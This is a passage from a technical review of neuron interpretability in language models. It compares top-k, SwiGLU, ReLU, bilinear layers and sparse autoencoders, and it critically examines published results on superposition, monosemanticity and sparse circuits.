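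Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, tried to protect image classifiers from attackers who use gradients to find tiny, harmful changes to an image. A small change to the input can change which neurons fire, which makes the output jump and the gradient useless for the attack. They reported better robustness than with ReLU in every test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) questions the basis of this defence, because earlier work had argued that hiding gradients is a fundamental flaw. Neither study examined what individual neurons respond to.

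### Sixty-four neurons out of 2,048

Top-k limits how many neurons fire at once, but not how many features each neuron responds to, so it doesn't prevent superposition. For example, a layer with four neurons and k = 2 can represent six features by giving each its own pair of neurons. Each neuron then responds to three features. The next matrix can add the activations of the two neurons in a pair, which gives 2 if that pair's feature is present and at most 1 if another is, and a threshold can separate the two cases.

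In a realistic case, the number of possible sets is vast. For k = 64 and 2,048 coordinates, the settings of a language model described below, it is

2,048! / (64!·1,984!) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹²²

With k = 1 there would be only 2,048 sets, but even k = 2 allows about 2.1 million.

These sets also interfere very little. Two sets of 64 chosen at random from 2,048 share only 64·64/2,048 = 2 neurons on average. Ahmad and Scheinkman use this kind of counting to argue that sparse codes are robust, because a random pattern will almost never match a stored one. But the same counting equally supports the claim that superposition works well in sparse codes.

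Top-k does encourage training to concentrate each feature in a few neurons when several features are present. If a token has thirty features and k is 64, each feature can use only about two neurons before top-k starts setting some of them to zero. But top-k doesn't discourage training from putting two features on the same neuron if they rarely occur together, which is how the neurons in the one-active-neuron example became polysemantic.

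A fixed k can even make neurons respond to more features. If 64 of 2,048 neurons fire on every token, the average neuron fires on one token in 32, far more often than a feature that occurs once in a thousand tokens. The average neuron must therefore represent something common, respond to many rare features, or sometimes fire when nothing relevant is present. Applying ReLU to the 64 selected neurons loosens this constraint, because it sets any negative values to zero and so allows fewer than 64 to fire.

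Top-k can help to separate features that are already in superposition in the vector that reaches the layer. Makhzani and Frey prove that the k largest matches are the correct ones if

k·μ ≤ zₖ / (2·z₁)

where μ is the largest overlap between any two of the patterns, and z₁ and zₖ are the strengths of the strongest and weakest features present. With five equally strong features, the overlap may be at most 0.1. If the weakest is half as strong as the strongest, the limit falls to 0.05. The theorem assumes that the layer has a pattern for each feature, which is the condition that language models probably fail to meet.

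### TopK Language Models

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with top-k built in. They wanted interpretable units without training a separate sparse autoencoder afterwards, because when an autoencoder misses a concept, it is unclear whether the autoencoder failed or the language model never represented the concept.

The model applies top-k to the hidden state that one transformer block passes to the next, rather than to the neurons inside the MLP layers. In all but the last two blocks, it keeps 64 of the 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates. The paper calls these coordinates neurons, although they belong to the residual stream. The residual stream has no privileged basis in an ordinary transformer, but top-k creates one because rotating the vector changes which values are largest.

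The researchers trained models with 8, 16 or 24 blocks on roughly 20 billion tokens of educational web text. The largest had about a billion parameters. To help training, they phased in top-k over the first fifth of the steps. All values passed through at first, and those outside the top k then shrank linearly to zero.

The table gives perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better.

| Blocks | Width 1,024, ordinary | Width 1,024, top-k | Width 2,048, ordinary | Width 2,048, top-k |
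|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.67 | 16.13 | 11.22 | 12.32 |
| 16 | 12.67 | 15.25 | 9.89 | 11.77 |
| 24 | 11.76 | 14.96 | 9.33 | 11.63 |

Takahashi and colleagues seem too generous in concluding that top-k "does not materially degrade" performance. At both widths, the top-k model with 24 blocks predicts text worse than the ordinary model with eight. The gap in loss between top-k and ordinary models grows from about 0.09 nats with eight blocks to between 0.22 and 0.24 with 24. Models using SoLU and layer normalization typically differed from ordinary ones by about 0.01 nats, though on different data.

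The accuracy scores are also worse than the researchers suggest when they call them largely on par with the baseline. On the ARC-Easy science questions, the 24-block models fall from 56 to 31 per cent and from 64 to 33 per cent, where guessing would score about 25 per cent. The top-k models match the baseline on WinoGrande, but both score close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Some figures may also be copying errors. In a test of different values of k, the accuracies for k = 8 are identical to those for k = 64 on all six benchmarks, and those for k = 128 are identical to the ordinary model's.

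In the same test, with eight blocks and a width of 1,024, raising k from 64 to 512 lowered perplexity only from 16.13 to 15.81. The ordinary model's perplexity was 14.67, so most of the gap remained even when half of the coordinates were kept. This is possibly because top-k selects the largest values rather than the largest magnitudes, so it tends to discard the negative values that an ordinary hidden state can contain.

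Making the model wider helped more. A top-k model with eight blocks and a width of 2,048 reached 12.32, much better than the ordinary model at half the width. The researchers kept the inner width of the MLP layers fixed when they widened the hidden state, to limit the growth in parameters. The wider model still has more parameters, and whether that is justified depends on how much one values the interpretability.

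### Are the coordinates more specialised?

The main evidence for interpretability is a measure called token entropy. For each coordinate, Takahashi and colleagues average the activation on every token in the vocabulary, divide by the total so that the results p add up to 1, and compute

H = −Σ p·log p

where the sum runs over the tokens. A coordinate with average activations of 4 on "work", 2 on "job", 2 on "task" and zero elsewhere has shares of ½, ¼ and ¼, and an entropy of 1.04 with natural logarithms. One that responds equally to all 32,000 tokens has an entropy of about 10.4.

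In the 24-block models, the average entropy was between 6 and 7 in the top-k blocks and jumped in the last two blocks, which don't use top-k. In the ordinary models, it was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the early blocks, dropped sharply, and then rose to between 8 and 9 near the output. If the logarithms are natural, an entropy of 6.5 corresponds to an even spread over about 670 tokens, and 9.4 to an even spread over about 12,000.

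So the coordinates respond to fewer tokens, but that doesn't make them monosemantic. A coordinate that fires equally on "work", "purple" and "seven" has an entropy of 1.10, almost the same as the coordinate for "work", "job" and "task". A coordinate that fires on anything related to music would have a much higher entropy, although it has a single meaning. Setting most activations to zero also tends to lower the entropy, whatever the remaining ones mean.

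A second measure, semantic entropy, is meant to check whether the tokens are related. It takes the tokens that activate a coordinate most on average, measures the similarity of every pair, sorts the similarities into 1,000 bins and computes the entropy of the distribution. The top-k models scored 3.0 to 3.7 and the ordinary ones 4.3 to 4.4. A low score means only that the similarities are close to one another, but they could all be low. A coordinate with only a few selected tokens also has few pairs to fill the bins, so it gets a low score even if the tokens are unrelated.

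The comparison is also uneven. The ordinary models' coordinates come from a residual stream without a privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful. These coordinates can also be negative, but the entropy formula needs positive shares. Comparing the top-k coordinates with the MLP neurons of an ordinary model, or with the units of a sparse autoencoder, would have been more informative.

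Takahashi and colleagues also tested whether single coordinates affect what the model writes. They chose some with low semantic entropy and labelled them by hand from the tokens that activated them most. They then added a constant, usually between 5 and 30, to the chosen coordinate at every position while the model continued "Once upon a time". Amplifying a coordinate labelled "history" produced text about Romans and Greeks, and amplifying one labelled "science" produced a story with scientists. The "number" coordinate produced little except number words. The "work" coordinate produced a repetitive passage about a power plant and an engine, which fits its label only loosely.

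Steering is better evidence than entropy that a coordinate has a particular effect, because it involves changing the coordinate directly. But the researchers present only a few selected examples, without a score or a comparison with randomly chosen coordinates. A coordinate that pushes the text towards science when amplified could also respond weakly to other things.

Building top-k into the model makes training easier to study, because researchers can follow the same coordinate from one checkpoint to the next. During the first thousand steps, the "work" coordinate responded selectively to that word only in the lower blocks, but later it did so in nearly all blocks. Without built-in top-k, researchers would have to train a new sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint and match units between them.

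### Choosing 128 neurons out of 160,000

A newer design selects a much smaller share of a much larger number of neurons. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaces each MLP layer with a large pool of neurons that have no activation function. A separate network scores all the neurons and picks the winners. The output for an incoming vector z is

Σ gᵢ·(rᵢ · z)·wᵢ

where the sum runs over the winners, rᵢ is the direction that neuron i reads, wᵢ is the direction it writes, and gᵢ is its score. Unlike in an ordinary top-k layer, a neuron wins because of its score from the gating network, whatever the size of its own response rᵢ·z.

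The layer has 16 parallel groups, and eight neurons fire in each, so 128 are active. In the configuration with about 4 billion parameters, each group has 10,000 neurons, so only 0.08 per cent of the layer is active on any token. The gating network avoids computing 10,000 scores per group by computing two lists of 100 scores and identifying each neuron by one entry from each list. Neurons that share an entry tend to fire together, so the architecture partly determines which combinations appear.

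Schug compared this layer with a GELU layer, a SwiGLU layer and two kinds of mixture-of-experts layer, giving every model the same amount of computation, and reports competitive or better perplexity at all four compute budgets. Matching computation favours the sparse layer, because a sparse model can have many more parameters for the same number of operations. It also doesn't guarantee equal training time, because current chips are built for dense calculations.

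Adding an ordinary activation function to the selected neurons made the model worse. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 18.2 without one, 20.6 with Swish, 20.8 with GELU and 21.1 with ReLU. The selection step evidently provides all the nonlinearity the layer needs.

The interpretability study examined which sets of neurons the gating network chose in a much smaller, four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. When Schug plotted these sets so that similar ones lay close together, punctuation marks formed clusters, as did the forms of "to be", and characters' names lay near pronouns. The sets nearest to the one for "dog" included those for "cat", "kitten" and "mouse". For "wore", the nearest sets were fairly distant and had no obvious connection to it.

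Schug then swapped the chosen neurons and their scores between sentences about different nouns. For example, given "The turtle was", the model should predict "slow", and the swap should move the prediction towards the other noun's adjective. The effects were moderate on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model behaves as if it had read the other noun. They were larger when Schug made the swap at the noun than at the last word before the prediction, and much larger when he swapped all four layers together than when he swapped any single layer.

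These results show that the sets of neurons are meaningful, but they don't establish what any single neuron means. If a combination of 128 neurons identifies a feature, the individual neurons could still be highly polysemantic, and Schug did not measure whether they were.

Still, there is some reason to expect neurons this sparse to have fewer meanings. In the 4-billion-parameter settings, the average neuron is active on about one token in 1,250, compared with one in 32 in Takahashi and colleagues' wider models, so it could be reserved for a fairly rare feature. Elhage and colleagues also expected superposition to lose its advantage if inactive neurons required almost no computation, and this design comes close to meeting that condition. Schug cites an April 2026 study by Jeremy Herbst and co-workers, who found that neurons in mixture-of-experts models tend to become less polysemantic as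 fewer experts are active.

Activations can also become sparser without a fixed k. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that training language models with sparser weights also made the residual stream's activations sparser. The part of the model needed for simple tasks was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar loss. This is direct evidence that a task involves fewer connections, but not that each neuron has one meaning.

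### Hard selection and soft competition

Top-k and SoLU both make neurons compete, but if no other features are present, top-k weakens a feature only when it uses more than k neurons. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, SoLU nearly erases a feature of length 12 that is spread evenly over 16 neurons, whereas top-k with k = 64 passes it on at full length. If the same feature is spread evenly over 128 neurons, top-k reduces its length to 8.5. For a feature that appears alone, top-k therefore creates no incentive during training to use one neuron rather than 64.

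If ten features with their own neurons occur together, SoLU alone greatly weakens each one, while top-k leaves all ten unchanged if k is at least ten. Top-k should therefore do less harm to a layer that is already monosemantic, as long as no more than k features are present at once. If more are present, top-k removes the weakest ones completely.

Top-k sets the output of every neuron outside the k strongest to exactly zero, so a later layer normalization cannot restore the differences between those neurons, as it can with SoLU's small values. Features in superposition can therefore no longer be hidden in those neurons, but they can still be hidden in weak activations among the k that fire. If ten strong features are present and k is 64, 54 neurons can still fire weakly, and an observer who looks only at the strongest activations would miss them, just as in a SoLU model.

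The hard cutoff also makes an output of zero difficult to interpret. With k = 2 and two other neurons at 3 and 2.5, a third neuron outputs 2.51 if its pre-activation is 2.51 but zero if it is 2.49, even though the feature it detects is almost equally present in both cases. With SoLU, the two outputs would differ only slightly.

A version that picks winners at random lies between the two. *Competing Mutual Information Constraints with Stochastic Competition-based Activations for Learning Diversified Representations* (2022) uses small blocks in which stronger neurons are more likely to win. If a softmax sets the probabilities, a block with pre-activations of 3 and 2.5 outputs the 3 about 62 per cent of the time and the 2.5 otherwise. The average outputs are 1.87 and 0.94, the same as SoLU would give for a layer of those two neurons. On any single input, however, one of the two outputs is zero,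 so a feature that relied on both neurons would always lose half of its signal. *DISCOVER* (2023) applies this random competition to image networks to make them interpretable, which was not the aim of most earlier work on winner-take-all layers.

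## How interpretable are neurons in language models with ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU?

Few language models in use have neurons that compete with one another. Most use SwiGLU, which has largely replaced ReLU and GELU, and all three compute each neuron separately. According to *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026), Nvidia's Nemotron-3 models instead use squared ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and squares the rest. If the neurons in ordinary models are already interpretable enough to work with, there is less reason to design special activation functions.

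### What each function does to a neuron

An inactive ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero, while an inactive GELU neuron usually outputs a small negative value. Squared ReLU keeps the exact zeros and increases large values relative to small ones. Doubling every pre-activation leaves the same neurons active but makes their outputs four times as large. Nemotron-3 uses squared ReLU, so it has two of the properties that Elhage and colleagues hoped would reduce polysemanticity: its activations can be sparse, and its outputs grow faster than its inputs. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether its neurons are easier to interpret.

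SwiGLU neurons are more complicated because each one is the product of a gate and a linear value, and either can be positive or negative. The table shows the four combinations.

| Gate | Linear value | Gate after Swish | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

A positive gate preserves the sign of the linear value. A negative gate reverses it and greatly shrinks the value, but the activation can still be large if the linear value is large enough. Swish is lowest at a gate of about −1.28, where it returns −0.28, so a linear value of −20 would give an activation of 5.6. That is almost the same activation as in the first row, from inputs with the opposite signs.

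A SwiGLU neuron can therefore have up to four different sets of triggers. Looking only at its largest positive activations reveals at most two of these sets, and telling them apart requires checking the gate.

The gate value alone is a poor guide to how strongly a SwiGLU neuron fires. Liu and colleagues compared methods that save computation by skipping weakly firing neurons. Methods that chose which neurons to skip using only the gate value or only the linear value damaged the model substantially as they skipped more. Liu and colleagues attribute this to ignoring the other value in the product, since a large gate value may be multiplied by a tiny linear value.

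### Neurons in ReLU and GELU models

In 2023, Elena Voita and colleagues studied neurons in the OPT language models, which use ReLU and range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Because ReLU outputs exactly zero when a neuron is inactive, they could simply record whether each neuron fired. Many neurons in the early layers detected particular tokens or short sequences of tokens. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 per cent of neurons never fired on a large and varied collection of text.

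Those silent neurons are hard to reconcile with the idea that models share neurons between features because they have too few. One possible explanation is that a ReLU neuron that never fires gets no training signal, so training can't bring it into use later, even if it would be useful. The study didn't measure how many of the active neurons were polysemantic.

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tried to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, which uses GELU. They gave GPT-4 texts on which a neuron fired and had it write a short explanation. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3 per cent) had explanations that scored at least 0.8, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to understand the model neuron by neuron.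 However, a low score doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic, because the neuron may have a single meaning that GPT-4 missed or described badly.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds. Over 100 million tokens, only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently fired on the same inputs. These neurons usually had clear interpretations. If training reliably gave each important feature its own neuron, we would expect far more matches. The unmatched neurons could still be interpretable, since two models might divide the same subject matter differently.

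However, individual GELU neurons can be quite selective. In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2024) switched off neurons for French in three sizes of Pythia, another family of GELU models. The loss rose much more on French text than on text in other languages, such as Dutch and Greek. This is good evidence that the neurons matter for French and not for other languages, but they could also matter for something unrelated to the language of the text.

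These studies don't establish whether ReLU or GELU gives more interpretable neurons, because they measured different things in models that also differ in size and training data. The OPT study recorded when neurons fired, while the GPT-2 studies scored explanations of neurons and matched neurons between models.

### The two sides of a gated neuron

Because gated neurons can have strongly negative activations, researchers now often describe a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In 2024 Dami Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce did this automatically for Llama 3.1 8B, a SwiGLU model. A language model proposed 20 descriptions, and a second model tried to predict the activations from each one. The team kept the description that gave the best predictions.

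*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists these descriptions for dozens of neurons. For some neurons, the positive and negative sides are related. One is positive on words such as "each" and "every one" and negative on phrases with "none". Another is positive on "there" in story introductions and negative on forms of "exist". But a third is positive on "There" and "Here" and negative on the letter G in text about train stations.

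A person reading activations can treat the third neuron as two monosemantic units, because the sign tells the two sides apart. The sides are less separate in the next matrix, which has only one row of weights for the neuron, so the neuron pushes the output in opposite directions for "There" and for the letter G. As in the toy models that store two features in one number, this should do little harm if the features rarely occur together and later layers can filter out the unwanted push.

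The descriptions are unreliable evidence. Arora and colleagues read the strongest examples for a few neurons and wrote their own descriptions, which are often more complicated. One neuron seems to be positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. The researchers call this a language-dependent neuron for singular nouns and third-person pronouns, which may be right, but another reader could reasonably call it polysemantic.

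Researchers can learn some things about a neuron from its weights, without looking at example inputs. In 2025, Sebastian Gerstner and Hinrich Schütze compared the directions that gated neurons read from the residual stream with the directions they write to it. A neuron that reads and writes nearly the same direction strengthens what it detects, while one that writes the opposite direction removes it. Across 12 models, strengthening neurons dominated in the early and middle layers, while later layers tended towards removal. This comparison helps explain what a neuron does, but the direction it strengthens could still represent a mixture of features.

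### Two hundred neurons for a grammar task

Arora and colleagues (ICML 2026) make the strongest case for ordinary neurons. They argue that neurons work as well as the units of a sparse autoencoder for finding circuits, the small parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour. Researchers looking for circuits usually replace neurons with these units, which belong to a separate network trained to rebuild the model's activations from a few active units out of many.

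Their main test is subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, a model should score "have" higher than "has". The task had four versions, each with 300 sentence pairs for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it. The measure m is the correct verb's score minus the incorrect verb's.

To test a circuit, they replaced every activation outside it with its average over a dataset and checked how much of the preference survived. With C for the circuit, M for the whole model and ∅ for a model in which every activation is an average:

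faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the whole model scores the correct verb 4 points above the incorrect one, and the fully averaged model scores it 0.5 points above. A circuit that scores it 3.65 points above has a faithfulness of (3.65 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5), or 0.9. The researchers also averaged the circuit and left everything else alone. The same formula then gives what they call completeness, which should be close to 0 if the circuit contains everything that matters.

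Testing every possible set of neurons would take far too long, so they estimated each neuron's contribution and kept the neurons with the largest estimates. The estimate multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the plural and singular sentences by the rate at which m changes with that activation, for small changes. If a neuron's activation falls from 2 to 0.5, and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to m, its estimated contribution is 1.5·0.3 = 0.45.

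Earlier comparisons of neurons with autoencoder units mostly used the output of the MLP layer, after the second matrix. Those coordinates belong to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, the circuits became about a hundred times smaller, though they were still somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder units.

A better estimate of each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap. The standard method, integrated gradients, averages the effect over several steps between the two sentences, in this case ten. The preferred method, RelP, needs only one calculation because it treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers. For a SwiGLU neuron with gate g and linear value u, it holds σ(g) at its current value in the product σ(g)·g·u.

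In a SwiGLU neuron, multiplying each input by its effect gives contributions that add up to twice the activation. For example, with a gate of 2 and a linear value of 3, the activation is 0.88·2·3 = 5.28, but the gate and the linear value contribute 5.28 each. RelP halves both contributions so that they add up to the activation.

With this method, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness in Llama 3.1 8B, roughly matching the autoencoder units. Results were similar for Gemma 2, whose gated layers use GELU instead of Swish. So the finding covers two kinds of gated layer, but not models with plain ReLU or GELU.

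Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may have let models represent more features without making their activations less sparse. That is plausible, but they didn't test it against a model without gates. It is equally possible that earlier GELU models would have looked sparse with the same method.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They excluded 12 neurons that were active on nearly everything, and their method then picked out 257 for this question. From these they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

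They then multiplied the activations in each group by a constant, which could be negative. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the groups' labels. For instance, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer.

A single neuron from the "say a capital" group, whose description was the word "is" in references to state capitals, had a surprisingly large effect. Scaling it between zero and twice its normal activation could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions tested. This suggests that the neuron is not just an arbitrary coordinate.

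The rest of the circuit is less clear. The researchers picked these 23 neurons, only 9 per cent of the 257, because their descriptions made sense. Even among these, one of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group has the description "words ending in 'un'". Those two neurons could be useful to the computation without representing Dallas or Austin.

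### A sparse circuit can have polysemantic neurons

A circuit can be sparse without its neurons being monosemantic, and vice versa, because sparsity means that one task needs few neurons, whereas monosemanticity depends on how a neuron behaves across all the text the model might see.

If the neuron for cats and cars is important for answering a question about cats and another about cars, it belongs in the circuits for both. Both circuits could be tiny, and a researcher who studied only the question about cars might never notice that the neuron also responds to cats.

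A sparse circuit for one task does little to limit what its neurons do in other tasks. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. If the model had 100,000 separate abilities that each used 200 neurons, the average neuron would take part in about 44 of them. This isn't a count of the neuron's meanings, because some abilities would share features.

A small circuit also does not rule out superposition. A circuit of 200 neurons could represent 200 features with one neuron each, or 20 features spread over ten neurons each, and be equally faithful in either case.

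A more direct test would compare circuits for many unrelated tasks, measure how often the same neurons appear, and check whether those neurons have the same function in each circuit. Arora and colleagues' four grammar tasks are too similar for this, and they include too few case studies.

Their result weakens the argument that activation functions need changing because researchers can't trace computations through ordinary neurons. It is less useful to someone who wants to inspect a neuron once and know everything it will respond to. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they also traced the connections, they needed about 100,000 to keep just over 80 per cent of the model's preference for the correct verb.

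### Changing only the activation function

One could test whether the activation function itself makes neurons easier to interpret by training language models that differ only in their activation function. Researchers have run such experiments, but they have mostly measured how well the models predict text.

The largest recent comparison is by Loshchilov and Ginsburg, who trained models with squared ReLU and SwiGLU at six sizes. They used a version of the Nemotron-3 architecture in which weights and activations have a fixed length. The table gives the loss on held-out text, where lower is better.

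| Total parameters | Squared ReLU | SwiGLU | Reduction with SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.588 | 1.582 | 0.38% |
| 2 billion | 1.483 | 1.473 | 0.64% |
| 4 billion | 1.393 | 1.386 | 0.49% |
| 7 billion | 1.331 | 1.322 | 0.65% |
| 14 billion | 1.249 | 1.237 | 0.94% |
| 30 billion | 1.175 | 1.166 | 0.82% |

SwiGLU performed best at every size with the same number of parameters and arithmetic operations, but ran up to 5 per cent slower. Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimate that a 1 per cent lower loss is equivalent to a 20 to 25 per cent saving in training. After subtracting the slowdown, the net saving is 15 to 20 per cent, which is roughly what a developer would give up by choosing squared ReLU, at least in this architecture. We can't tell whether more interpretable neurons would compensate for this, because the experiment didn't measure interpretability.

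Researchers can also take a trained SwiGLU model, replace Swish with ReLU and train it further. They do this to make models faster, since a neuron whose activation is exactly zero needs no further computation. In 2024, Chenyang Song and colleagues reported that about 89 per cent of the activations in a converted Llama 2 7B were zero, with performance comparable to the original.

The further training is essential. Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, replaced Swish with ReLU while fine-tuning Llama models on small datasets, and the models collapsed. The two functions look alike on a graph, but at a gate of 0.5 Swish returns 0.31 and ReLU returns 0.5, so a neuron with a gate this weak becomes about 60 per cent stronger. Changes like this in every layer can easily add up to more than brief fine-tuning can repair.

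Models converted to ReLU would be useful for studying interpretability because the original and the converted model start with the same neurons. A researcher could follow one neuron through the conversion and check whether its weaker meanings disappear. The original would need the same extra training so that the researcher could separate the effect of ReLU from the effect of more data.

No study seems to have compared how interpretable neurons are in language models that differ only in whether they use ReLU, GELU or SwiGLU. The closest evidence is the human ratings of SoLU and its baseline, which don't help in choosing between the functions that most models have used.

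### Layers with no activation function

A bilinear layer avoids the problem of interpreting neurons by dropping the function from the gate:

Bilinear(x) = xW ⊗ xV

In a bilinear layer, each neuron is the product of two weighted sums, with no activation function applied to either. In Shazeer's 2020 comparison, the bilinear model's log-perplexity was 1.648, closer to SwiGLU's than to GELU's, so the multiplication provides most of the benefit of gating.

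Without Swish, researchers can analyse the whole layer from its weights. Choose a direction in the output, such as one that makes a particular token more likely. The layer's push in that direction is a sum of products of the inputs, and algebra can always rewrite such a sum as

Σₖ λₖ·(eₖ · x)²

The vectors eₖ are perpendicular directions in the input, and each λₖ measures how strongly its direction raises or lowers the output. If one neuron multiplies x₁ by x₂, for example, then

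x₁·x₂ = ½·((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½·((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

For the input (3, 1), the right-hand side is 4 − 1 = 3, which matches the left-hand side. We can tell from the two directions that the output rises when the two inputs agree and falls when they differ, without collecting texts on which the neuron fires.

In 2025, Michael Pearce, Thomas Dooms and colleagues applied this analysis to image classifiers and small language models. They found that a few directions often accounted for most of the computation and that many of these directions were interpretable. They also identified small circuits in a language model from its weights alone.

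In this approach, it matters little whether neurons are polysemantic, because they aren't a unique description of the layer. For example, two neurons that square x₁ and x₂ and add the results have the same effect as two that square (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. However, someone has to choose an output direction first, and different questions about the model call for different directions. Squaring also ignores signs, so each input direction responds equally to an input and its opposite.

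Most current models use SwiGLU, so the exact analysis of bilinear layers doesn't apply to them. RelP allows a similar analysis for a single input by fixing σ(g), which makes a SwiGLU layer bilinear. But σ(g) changes with every input, so this can't produce one description of the layer that holds for all text.

### Do monosemantic neurons help or hinder a model?

Wang and colleagues believe that monosemantic neurons make models worse. They propose that large models perform well partly because they have fewer of these neurons, and that training should suppress the ones that remain. If they are right, developers have a reason to avoid any activation function that encourages monosemantic neurons.

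Part of their evidence is that switching off a neuron for French increased the loss on French text less in larger Pythia models than in smaller ones. A follow-up paper, *Learning Towards Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2025), sampled 1,000 neurons from each of six Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. By its score, monosemanticity declined as model size increased.

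The score compares a neuron's current value z with its past mean and variance:

score = (z − mean)² / variance

A neuron with a mean of 1 and a variance of 4 gets a score of 9 when it reaches 7. The score takes little compute during training, but it measures only how unusual the value is, not what caused it. If a neuron fires on a share p of inputs, always with the same positive value, and is otherwise zero, its score when it fires is (1 − p)/p, regardless of what those inputs have in common. A neuron for a single feature that occurs in 2 per cent of inputs scores 49. A neuron that responds to two unrelated features, each in 0.5 per cent of inputs, scores 99, so it appears about twice as monosemantic even though it responds to more features.

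The follow-up partly addresses this by using labelled text, such as documents in nine languages, and averaging the score over the inputs with each label. The follow-up confirms that neurons already known to detect a label score highly on that label. But larger models may divide features more finely. If several neurons for particular French words replace a single neuron for French, each will score lower on "French" even though its meaning is narrower.

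Wang and colleagues' 2024 method suppresses monosemantic neurons by finding the neuron with the highest score and replacing its value with its mean, so the rest of the network has to work without the original value. This replacement alone can strengthen the neuron instead. If a neuron's value is 7 and the network receives its mean of 1, training pushes the value up, and the neuron rises to 8. The researchers therefore reversed the training signal, so the neuron falls to 6.

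The gains were small. On a set of language tasks, the average score of BERT, a 2018 language model, rose from 79.6 to 80.2, or to 80.5 after tuning. The smallest of three image classifiers improved from 80.9 to 81.1 per cent accuracy. The largest stayed at 85.1 per cent and reached 85.2 only after the researchers tuned the method.

The simpler method, which pushes neurons toward monosemanticity instead of away from it, did nearly as well. It scored 79.8 on the language tasks and matched the reversed method on two of the three image classifiers without tuning. On the largest classifier, the researchers confirmed by their own score that it made the neurons more monosemantic. If the gains came from suppressing monosemanticity, this method should have made the models worse. A likelier explanation is that hiding an unusually active neuron discourages the network from relying too heavily on any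 one neuron, much as dropout does.

Yan and colleagues argue the opposite, that training should encourage monosemanticity. They first dispute the trend with model size. A measure based on each neuron's bias and input weights was higher in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model than in the 6.9-billion one, but lower in the 1-billion model than in the 1.4-billion one. The measure showed no consistent trend across GPT-2 models either.

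Under that measure, a strongly negative bias counts as a sign that many features are in superposition, but in the toy models of Jermyn and colleagues, the monosemantic neurons were the ones with negative biases. What a negative bias indicates probably depends on the task, so the measure is a doubtful basis for comparing models.

Llama models have no bias terms, so Yan and colleagues switched to measuring how different a layer's activations are on different inputs. They added a penalty for similar activations to direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. GPT-3.5 judged the results. Llama 2 7B's score rose from 44 to 56 on avoiding toxic text and from 46 to 53 on rephrasing negative thoughts. Llama 3 8B's toxicity score rose only from 56 to 57, while training with an ordinary penalty on activity gave 58.

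Different inputs can have very different activations even if every neuron is polysemantic. For example, the penalty would not affect perpendicular features, even if they aren't aligned with individual neurons. Yan and colleagues also define a Llama neuron's activation as its linear value without the gate, so they don't measure how strongly the neuron fires.

The two groups' results don't really conflict, because they changed different models in different ways and neither directly measured how many features a neuron responds to. Yan and colleagues attribute much of their improvement to reduced overfitting to a small set of preferences, which could help a model even if its neurons became no easier to interpret.

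## How do ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU compare in sparse autoencoders?

Most researchers who want monosemantic units now leave a model's neurons unchanged and train a separate, wider layer on their activations. Bricken and colleagues turned to this approach after their models with one active neuron per layer still had polysemantic neurons. They also tried standard methods for extracting features from a trained model, but these overfitted, and the team worried that the methods might find features the model can't access. A sparse autoencoder is weaker and has a structure similar to an MLP layer, so the model could plausibly use any feature the autoencoder can extract.

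A separate layer also avoids the tradeoff between interpretability and performance, because it leaves the model's predictions unchanged and can have as many units as researchers have the computing resources to train. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 units on the neurons' activations.

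### Encode, select, rebuild

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector x of activations from the model and computes a pre-activation for each of its units. It then applies an activation function that leaves only a few units active, and rebuilds the vector from those:

f = act(E(x − b) + c)

x′ = Df + b

E and D are matrices, and b and c are learned biases. Each column of D is the direction that one unit represents. If only units 7 and 30 are active, with activations of 2 and 0.5, the rebuilt vector is b plus twice the direction of unit 7 plus half the direction of unit 30.

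In the original version, the activation function is ReLU, and the loss is the squared error plus an L1 penalty on the units' values:

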